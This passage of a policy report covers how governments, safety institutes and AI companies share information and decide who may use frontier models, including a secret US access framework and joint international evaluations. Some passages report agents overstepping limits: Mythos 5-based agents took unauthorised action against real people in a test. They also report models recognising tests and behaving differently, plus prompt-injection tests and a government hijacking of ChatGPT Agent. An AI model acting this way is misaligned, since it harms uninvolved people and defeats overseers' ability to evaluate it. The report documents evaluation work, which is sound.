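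Officials said on 3 August that the framework was complete and presented it to more than ten companies at the White House the next day. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would store models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them, and have officials from several agencies share the review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported, citing two people at the meeting, that models with public weights were exempt for now.

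Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had edited a draft in late July, while companies that weren't invited to the meeting knew almost nothing about its contents. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favours large companies. Developers that have read the rules can prepare the right tests and documents months ahead, while others may not find out what they need until their model is ready.

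In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described confusion about the programme and strong demand among companies to become trusted partners. By mid-October, the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. The White House doesn't appear to have published the framework or a list of partners since then.

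### Four roles for a government

A government that wants some influence over access can take on at least four roles. It can combine them, as the United States has, but each affects companies and applicants differently.

| Role | What companies learn from one another | What becomes secret | What a refused applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive briefings | Nothing, unless officials pass lessons on | The briefings | Ask the company to reconsider |
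| Run the exchange | Methods and failures, if they trust the host | The shared records | Ask the company to reconsider |
| Publish criteria | A common minimum, and how others meet it | Threat information behind some of the criteria | Show that it meets the criteria, and appeal if the rules allow it |
| Approve users | At most, who was accepted | The reasons, and often the list | Nothing it can enforce under the June order |

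**Briefings** let the company decide who gets access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements in May to test models before and after release. The agreements gave the government access but no say in who else got it. After the June ban, Anthropic promised officials more, including early access to its safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. An agency that hears from five companies could notice, for example, that three of them have accepted the same type of forged certificate. It could then warn the other two, if the companies had agreed in advance on what it may share.

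**An exchange run by the government** could go further. Gold Eagle already collects reports of software flaws from many organisations, and a similar body could collect records of vetting. It could invite developers that don't qualify for the Frontier Model Forum, and it would have no model of its own to sell. But companies may be afraid to confide in it. The June ban followed a report about a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, and a company that remembers this will hesitate to write down its own failures. Like the companies' planned standards body, the exchange would need separate staff and records, with a written exception for immediate danger. Its members would still need the antitrust precautions described earlier.

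RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the June events, recommends that governments **publish their criteria** for what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to show. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Those powers concern the regulator's own access, so they are a precedent for publishing the rules but not for deciding which customers get access.

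A government can publish most of its rules and still protect secrets. It could use the sorting procedure that Larch's developer applied to its own records:

| Item | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply, with what evidence | Publish | Honest firms can prepare, and forgers gain little |
| Who decides, and by when | Publish | It helps no attacker |
| Number of applicants approved and refused | Publish once a year | Totals identify nobody |
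| Test tasks and the exact threshold | Keep classified | A developer could train its model to score just below it |
| Intelligence about an applicant | Keep classified, but let a judge see it | It could expose a source |

**Approving users** teaches companies the least. If officials admit one security firm and refuse another without giving reasons, Larch's developer learns the two decisions but not how officials made them. If every company uses the same government list, a firm that officials wrongly refuse also can't get access by applying to another developer. The identical rule in the earlier example had the same effect, with all five companies refusing the same tenth of legitimate researchers.

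The work would also be hard to scale. Officials can examine 20 customers individually, but not the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expected. In the invented record, each application takes five staff hours. At that rate, 200,000 applications would take a million hours, or about a year's work for 550 people. A government would have to automate its checks or keep the list short, and a short list would leave out most defenders.

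Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the June process as "No law. No process. No oversight." A refused applicant may not know whom to ask, because the company can blame the government, and the government can reply that participation is voluntary and the company made the decision. The applicant might be able to sue under another law, but it would first have to find out who refused it and why.

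The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes how an administration could abuse such a list by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. The think tank, a critic of the administration, presents this as a hypothetical, but without a published list, outsiders couldn't check whether it had happened.

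### Companies that bargain alone

Louise Marie Hurel argues in a RUSI commentary that companies are easier to pressure because they have no common standard for access. Each company has invented its own tiers and criteria, so officials who want a change can negotiate with one company at a time, and that company has no shared rule to cite. Hurel calls the danger "capture", meaning a government can shape what a company offers and to whom.

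A company can lose money by refusing the government, while a close relationship with it may help the company win contracts. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and RUSI doubts that a company in that position has much leverage.

Suppose officials ask Larch's developer to drop every security firm with foreign owners. If it refuses, a competitor that agrees may get the government's business. But if five developers had already published a rule that they act on such requests only when they come in writing with a reason, the developer could ask for a written request and a reason, and officials would find it harder to present this as one company's defiance.

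The June events fit the argument. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI accepted a limited release that it openly disliked. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment, though OpenAI said only that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the system as a soft form of compliance, in which companies can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

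Still, this one episode can't show that a common standard would have changed the result. Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department had nothing to do with access tiers. RUSI concedes that a standard wouldn't remove the pressure. A standard could even help a government that influenced it, because officials who wrote the definition of a trusted customer would affect every company at once. Drafting the standard openly, with evaluators and foreign institutes, would make such influence harder.

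Competition law limits what the standard could contain. If it listed customers for companies to refuse, it would look like the joint refusals discussed earlier. A standard for handling official requests is safer because it doesn't restrict which customers companies serve. It could cover what a company asks for, what it records and what it tells the applicant.

Companies may not agree on much more than that. According to 高, OpenAI wants national rules that replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes replacing them with anything weaker and supports mandatory tests. Google prefers an independent body under federal supervision, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models with public weights. RUSI suggests starting with shared terms and minimum disclosures before moving to formal standards. The June dispute led to one small start of this kind, when Anthropic began drafting its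 jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

### The case for state control

Suppose a foreign intelligence service sets up a security firm with a real office, accredited testers and satisfied clients. The firm would pass every check that Larch's developer makes, and probably its competitors' checks too. A US intelligence agency might know who is behind the firm but not be able to say so without exposing its source. Companies can't learn this from one another, however well they share their methods.

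Companies also have a commercial stake in whom they admit. They may be too lenient with a large customer because of the revenue it brings, and too strict with a firm that competes with their own security products. If vetting fails, much of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company, such as patients in a hospital that attackers shut down. An elected government is more accountable to those people than a company is.

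Some of the strongest critics of the June process accept part of this. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic wrote in its statement on the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

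But officials have interests of their own. The government buys AI models, argues with the companies that make them, and has political friends and opponents. Its secret information is about particular applicants, which is a much better reason to let it block those applicants than to let it choose who else gets access.

A law could give the government that narrower power. Larch's developer would vet firms under published criteria and send the names of the 31 it approved to officials, who would have ten working days to object to any of them. The developer could admit the rest. An objection would bind every developer, so all of them could refuse the firm without agreeing among themselves, just as they can with someone under sanctions. The firm would learn that the government had objected, and if it appealed, a judge with a security clearance would review the classified reasons. The companies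 would still do the vetting, so they would still have methods to compare, and the developer would learn from each objection that its own checks had missed something. Congress would have to create this power, because the June order rules out mandatory preclearance.

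## Sharing across countries

Larch's developer also has customers, evaluators and attackers outside the United States. Information about AI models crosses borders in three main ways: government institutes test models together, the EU can demand access by law, and companies publish promises and reports. So far, countries have learned much more from this about testing models than about deciding who may use them.

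### The institutes' network

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After talks in San Diego a year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members exchange testing methods and results. The network can't order a developer to open a model for testing, and its advice isn't binding.

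The network published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It is for outside evaluators who use software, often another language model, to grade a model's answers. It recommends that evaluators set aside some test questions, typically 20 to 30%, for the final result, so that adjusting their prompts doesn't inflate the score. They should record whether safeguards were on or off. They should also compare early results with the developer's own scores, because a provider may be serving a weaker version of the model than the one they meant to test.

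The guide leaves out tests of safeguards and of agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Larch's developer would need both kinds of test to decide whether security firms can safely have fewer restrictions. Members plan to focus particularly on agents in future guidance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

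The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is more directly useful for access decisions. It recommends that evaluators publish their purpose, methods, the exact version they tested and likely sources of error, but withhold details that would help someone misuse the model or spoil the test. A company could similarly publish the error rates of its vetting and how it counted errors, but not the forged documents it used to test the process.

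### What the joint tests found

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's three published joint tests. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led a pilot in 2024. For the second test, members produced 6,000 translated prompts and tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (the network's report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

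The third test, from July 2025, covered agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members gave two models 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Members translated the tasks from English into eight languages. Two other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the judgements.

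One judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

These results are a warning for customer vetting too, because a company with 200,000 applicants will want a model to read their documents. Seah and colleagues tested judgements about agents, not applications, but a company that automates vetting should measure the model's mistakes separately in each language.

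The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran two models with public weights on 119 hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference to success. The choice of exercises mattered most, so if two institutes rate the same model differently, one may just have used harder tests. The United States didn't take part, but the others were able to use its published version of one set of exercises without negotiating an agreement.

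Members have shared methods more evenly than control over the joint tests. Adan and colleagues found that in every joint test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no public record of it running a model in any joint test. There is no such record for Canada either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work. Either country may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

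A joint test of vetting could follow this advice. Kenya's institute could collect genuine paperwork from Kenyan security firms, with their permission, add some forgeries, and submit both to several participating AI companies. The institute would score the results itself. The companies would learn whether rules designed around American paperwork keep out honest Kenyan firms.

Smaller groups can also follow up on what the network finds. After the third test showed that agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, Singapore and South Korea studied the problem together. Their report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), covers 12 routine office tasks. The two institutes also used the work to share testing expertise.

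### Voluntary access before release

Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, eight developers agreed to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but the institute then had trouble getting access, according to the Canadian news site The Logic. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access. Later that year, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Canada's institute has an agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere.

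Companies have fixed problems as a result. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can act on a user's behalf. CAISI combined them with a way to hijack the agent and took control in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For these tests, AISI used versions that refused fewer requests, and it could read the reasoning of the model that monitored them.

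There is good evidence that deep access helps the developer that grants it. Other developers and countries learn less, because nobody wants to publish a working attack. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the international network of AI safety institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Developers could make sharing easier by stating in their agreements which general lessons an institute may pass on.

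### The US request to go first

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI later tested Mythos 5, though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations after a government review.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a UK government spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

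On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

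The request covered models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to comply. The company had offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and wrote that it was coordinating with the government to reach more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic declined to comment on the request. OpenAI also declined, so its response is unclear.

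The US government reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that US developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). This restored the earlier voluntary arrangement, in which each developer decides whether to give AISI access to a model.

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of pressure from Washington, an incident during an earlier AISI test, or both. In that test, agents running on Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

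Commentators disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it the start of a trend. He argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its US counterpart.

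The order of testing matters because there is little time before a release. Suppose Larch's developer allows 30 business days for government tests, and each institute needs 20. If the US and UK test at the same time, both can finish. If the UK has to wait for the US, it gets only 10 days, and a third country gets none. Three countries testing one after another would need 60 business days, eight weeks more than if they tested at the same time.

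A narrower rule would address the reasonable American worry about unprotected systems. Every institute could start on the same day and immediately tell the US government about any serious flaw that affected American systems. The US would then have time to fix its systems without making a trusted ally wait.

### What EU law can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, so the EU doesn't have to rely entirely on invitations. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check that the company is following the Act. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

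Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself when the documents aren't enough or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

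The Commission could probably use Article 91 to ask how Larch's developer vets security firms, if the developer relied on vetting to control a serious risk. The Commission would have to protect the company's trade secrets, but Article 78 of the Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. In principle, it could therefore tell UK authorities which checks had failed at several companies.

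These powers belong to the Commission and don't give other EU bodies or European customers a right to use a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, The Next Web reported, and it still couldn't use Mythos 5.1. A model that a company offers only to American organisations may not fall under the Act. The fining power is only four months old, so there is little experience to judge it by.

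Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the code, signatories should generally bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models and give them "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". A company could use the word for a week of ordinary queries or for letting evaluators look inside the model. The three access levels described earlier were partly an attempt to fill this gap.

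RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which summarises a May event on the secure-access framework described earlier, reports that experts, too, still lack a shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards. Participants thought API access alone was becoming inadequate, partly because models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

The Commission could start by asking every signatory what each evaluator was allowed to do, for how many days and with what information, and then publishing the range without naming companies. A company at the bottom of the range would see what others had provided, and the Commission would have evidence for setting a minimum level of access.

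### Promises and published reports

Before it hosted the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies. It also released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a collection of practices to compare those policies with. The collection covers nine areas, including outside testing, protection of weights and monitoring for misuse. It suggests that companies give governments and other AI companies details of how they assess and reduce risks. The government called it a "potential menu" and made none of it mandatory. A company could use it to find practices it had overlooked, but not to learn which ones worked best.

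The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further because companies signed them. Sixteen signed at first, including China's Zhipu AI. Besides the transparency promises described earlier, they agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and to protect unreleased weights. They also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The main result is a set of published safety policies, which METR and others have compared.

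The G7 countries took another approach with the Hiroshima process, named after their 2023 summit. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Companies take part voluntarily and write their own answers. The first 20 organisations published theirs in spring 2025. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare a Japanese company with an American one fairly easily, although the common format doesn't prevent vague answers.

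The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Call promises shared alerts, but these might not cover an attacker who switches from a signatory's model to Google's.

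| Text | Who has agreed to it | What it covers on access | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK collection (2023) | Nobody has to follow it | Whether to offer a model through an API or publish it; monitoring for misuse | Which practices work best |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | Outside evaluation; security of unreleased weights | How much access evaluators need |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Organisations that choose to report | Outside testing; security of weights | Results of vetting, such as wrongful refusals |
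| Paris Call (2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines and common limits on risk |

None of these texts calls for companies to report the results of their customer vetting. The OECD could fix this with little extra work by adding a few questions to its form: which groups can use models that the public can't, what proof they need, and what share of applicants the company refused and later found to be legitimate. It would have to define the last figure carefully. It should also avoid ranking companies by that figure, because a company that looks hard for its mistakes will report more of them.

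### Export rules and conflicting duties

Export rules can interrupt access suddenly, as the June directive against Anthropic showed. They can also affect conversations, because under US rules giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in California. An ordinary description of customer vetting is unlikely to be controlled, but a detailed account of how Larch finds flaws in a weapons system might be. A company lawyer who is unsure may forbid both.

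Export controls generally don't cover information that a company has made public, so publishing a method can be legally simpler than emailing it to one foreign developer. Publishing works well for lists of documents and ways of counting errors. Companies can't safely publish details that would help attackers, so sharing those requires advice from an export lawyer or a channel between governments.

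Members of an international exchange may also have different duties to report what they hear. EU law requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. If a European member learns through the exchange that its own model was involved in an attack, it may have to report that. Before anyone shares a failure, each member should state what it would have to report, to whom and how quickly, so that a company doesn't accidentally inform a regulator in another country.

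### Chinese developers and published weights

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. In AISI's cyber tests, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged closed models by four to seven months, the figure given earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months, so restricting a closed model like Larch now leaves less time before open-weight models catch up.

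Some developers also differ sharply in their attitudes to distillation. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, its licence expressly allowed distillation, whereas several American companies try to stop outsiders from distilling their models without permission.

A developer that publishes weights can't vet users or recall copies, so most of the practices in Larch's records would be useless to it. Before publishing, it could, for example, test whether fine-tuning brings back a dangerous ability. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for biological models with public weights, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Findings like these are worth sharing with every developer.

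Chinese companies also run hosted services, and they have experience with identity checks because Chinese law requires them. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers of AI-generated content services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or ID number. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require security assessments and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. Providers must also act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their service, and report them to the authorities.

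Western companies could learn from this how many honest users fail an identity check and how much the checks cost at very large scale. But the rules have a different purpose. The *Interim Measures* also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so a method for detecting misuse could help officials find critics of the government. Larch's developer should therefore add a fifth test to its sorting procedure, for whether an item could help any government persecute people.

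Chinese law also complicates sharing information about software flaws. China's *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products* (2021) give companies two days to report a flaw in their own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They also forbid people from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. An American company that warns a Chinese developer about a flaw in its product should therefore assume that the Chinese government will soon know too, and it can't expect much information about flaws in third parties' products in return.

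There is still some common ground. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made their own safety commitments, which cover testing by simulated attackers and greater transparency. The table lists suggestions for what Larch's developer could share with companies like these, subject to legal advice.

| Item | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting criteria and ways to count errors | Yes, by publishing them | They give attackers little help |
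| How to test whether fine-tuning removes safeguards | Yes, without the dangerous test questions | It makes published models safer everywhere |
| A serious flaw in a Chinese developer's own model | Yes, with that developer, if the benefit outweighs the risk | Only the developer can fix it, but its government will probably find out |
| An unfixed flaw in Larch | No | Someone could use it before the developer fixes it |
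| Detection signals | No | They could help attackers hide or help officials watch critics |
| Customers' names and applications | No | They could expose people to pressure |

### A few allies or a global body

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could set standards: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a group that adds China, and a globally inclusive body. It rates the Seoul group high on expertise and speed of response, but low on legitimacy. It considers such a group best suited to standards that depend on shared values, such as how much risk to accept from a frontier model.

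A small group can also keep secrets more easily. If five institutes hold the details of a jailbreak and somebody leaks them, the others can investigate. A group of 100 would probably stop sharing such details. However, the September request shows that two close allies with a formal agreement can still fall out over who gets a model first, so even a group of allies needs written rules on timing.

The first argument for a global body is that attackers can use a model from any country. In the earlier example of five companies, the careful ones gained most by helping the weakest, and the weakest may well be outside the alliance. Countries without a frontier developer also have knowledge that the others lack, as Kenya showed when it wrote fraud tasks for the third joint test. Access decisions affect these countries too, so they have a fair claim to help set the standards.

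A global body would be slower, and its members might agree only on standards too vague to change anything. Governments that want to control their citizens could use it to promote intrusive identity checks. These problems are most serious when a body has to agree on binding rules, and much smaller if its members only publish what they have tried and what went wrong.

The better choice therefore depends on what countries want to exchange. Warnings about an unfixed flaw or a live attack belong in a small group that can act within hours. Most vetting methods are less sensitive, and the developers who need them most may be in countries that no alliance would admit. The existing network could serve both purposes if its members kept urgent warnings among themselves and published the general lessons later, perhaps after six months. It would also need to invite China and other non-members to its open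 technical meetings, where they could present their methods without seeing anyone's secrets.

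## Checking whether good practice has spread

An exchange can meet every month and circulate dozens of records without changing how any member vets applicants. Its organisers need evidence at three levels: that a member sent information, that another member changed its practice as a result, and that companies then suffered less misuse or refused fewer honest applicants. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, if members read 80 of every 100 warnings, act on half of those, and the action helps a quarter of the time, only 10 of the 100 warnings help.

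| Level of evidence | Possible measure | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member sent information | Share of members that sent a record this quarter | Records may be old or trivial | Ask recipients whether they learned anything new |
| A recipient changed its practice | Days from a shared warning to a fix | Members may leave out warnings they ignored | Count every recipient |
| A recipient changed its practice | Agreement on identical test applications | Members may agree on the wrong answer | Use applications whose right answer is known |
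| Harm or wrongful refusal fell | Resale cases, or honest applicants refused | Companies that look harder find more | Plant test cases to see how many the companies notice |

### Measuring a change in practice

Suppose the exchange warns six members that forgers are copying a testing certificate. Three members fix their checks, after 4, 9 and 11 days, and the other three still haven't after 90 days. The average time to a fix is 8 days, but this leaves out the three members that haven't fixed their checks. It would be more honest to report that half of the members fixed the problem within 11 days and half still hadn't after 90. A member may also call the problem fixed when it has only emailed its reviewers about it. The operator can test whether the member's checks work by submitting another forged certificate.

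Even a real fix may not be due to the warning, since the company may have spotted the forgeries itself. To test this with lessons that aren't urgent, the operator could choose three of the six members at random and tell them a month before the others. Suppose exactly three companies change their practice during that month, all of them told early. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if the notice had no effect, the chance that these three would be the ones told early is 1 in 20. The operator shouldn't do this with a live attack, because the companies left waiting would be exposed.

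An exchange could compare its members' decisions by sending them all the same 20 test applications, extending the earlier plan for two companies to test each other. The operator could then count how often pairs of companies agreed. But two companies that each approved 80% of applications at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so their agreeing 70% of the time would be little more than chance. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that good practice had spread, since companies that refused all 20 applications would also agree perfectly.

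High agreement may also mean that all members have adopted the same rule, which can shut an honest applicant out everywhere. The exchange should therefore aim for fewer mistakes, whether or not members agree more. Aiming for agreement would also carry a legal risk, because minutes recording praise for members' matching decisions would be awkward evidence in an antitrust case.

### Measuring harm

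Misuse is harder to count because companies only know about the cases they catch. If members' customers resold access 20 times one year and 12 times the next, but the share of cases that members detected rose from 25% to 75%, recorded cases would rise from 5 to 9. An exchange that had cut resale by 40% would therefore appear to have increased it.

Members can correct for missed cases by planting test cases. With a few customers' permission, testers could break the rules using those customers' accounts, and members would count how many of the planted cases they noticed. If they noticed three quarters, the 9 recorded cases would suggest about 12 real ones, though the estimate would be rough with numbers this small.

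Resellers may also move to companies outside the exchange, so members' figures could improve while the total amount of reselling stays the same. The price of resold accounts on criminal forums is an indirect sign of that total. A rise suggests the accounts have become scarcer, though it could also mean the model has become more useful.

Wrongful refusals can fall for a bad reason as well, if honest firms stop applying. Companies should count abandoned applications alongside refusals.

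It may take years to prove that the exchange has reduced harm. But after twelve months, members should be able to name at least one practice that a company changed and show the record that prompted the change. If they can't, the exchange probably isn't spreading good practice.

### METR's comparison of safety policies

Most of the public evidence on AI companies consists of documents. In August 2024, METR compared the published safety policies of three developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025, METR had twelve to compare. These are its counts for the elements closest to access decisions:

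| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies have an entry under this heading, but the entries differ greatly. Cohere's lists blocklists, filters and human review, while NVIDIA's describes limits on fine-tuning without safeguards. Only three companies mention vetted or verified users in the passages METR quotes here. Anthropic would set criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, Microsoft may share a new model with trusted users first, and Google DeepMind lists user verification as one possible safeguard. However, the passages are selective, and OpenAI's doesn't mention vetted users even though the company runs Daybreak.

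The comparison is also becoming dated, since it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1. METR cautions on the same page that listing a policy doesn't mean endorsing it.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes further than METR by grading the companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked seven experts to judge nine companies on public evidence and survey answers gathered up to 3 June. The table compares the July grades for information sharing with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

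| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D |
| xAI | C | D |
| DeepSeek | C− | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | D− |

Of the eight companies in both editions, two rose and six fell, and their average dropped from about 2.0 to 1.7 on the index's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4 points. If good practice were spreading from the leaders, the weaker companies should have been catching up, but only Meta was. Small changes mean little, though, because each expert decides how to weight the evidence and the panel gained a member between the two editions.

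The grade also covers little of the information an access exchange would need. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, has signed the EU's code, and has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. None of them measures customer vetting. The index's only evidence of sharing between companies is the Frontier Model Forum's announcement that members had shared information, which the index notes didn't specify which firms or what kinds of information. The announcement is evidence only that information was sent, and the Forum gave no figures when it later claimed safety improvements.

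The index is more useful on access for outside evaluators. It records what each company disclosed about testing before the release of its main model:

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Unreleased version, with its full reasoning | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks |
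| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | Two to three weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular | Version without safety training or filters | Not stated |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Apollo Research worked with three of these companies, so it could have passed good practice between them as far as its confidentiality agreements allowed, but the table can't show whether it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same range for their longest test. This doesn't establish that they share a standard, because two tests in that range could differ by several days. Even three weeks is less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum.

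None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its own internal tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume their official statements are true. Its evidence also predates OpenAI's November pilot with embedded assessors.

### Why similar documents prove little

Nine more companies published safety policies in the 16 months between METR's two comparisons. They could have learned from the first three, but there are other possible reasons they published. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish such policies, and four more companies joined them later. California's Senate Bill 53 then required large developers to publish a framework covering many of the same subjects, and the EU's code has similar provisions. Companies that follow the same commitments and rules will write similar policies even if they never talk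 to each other.

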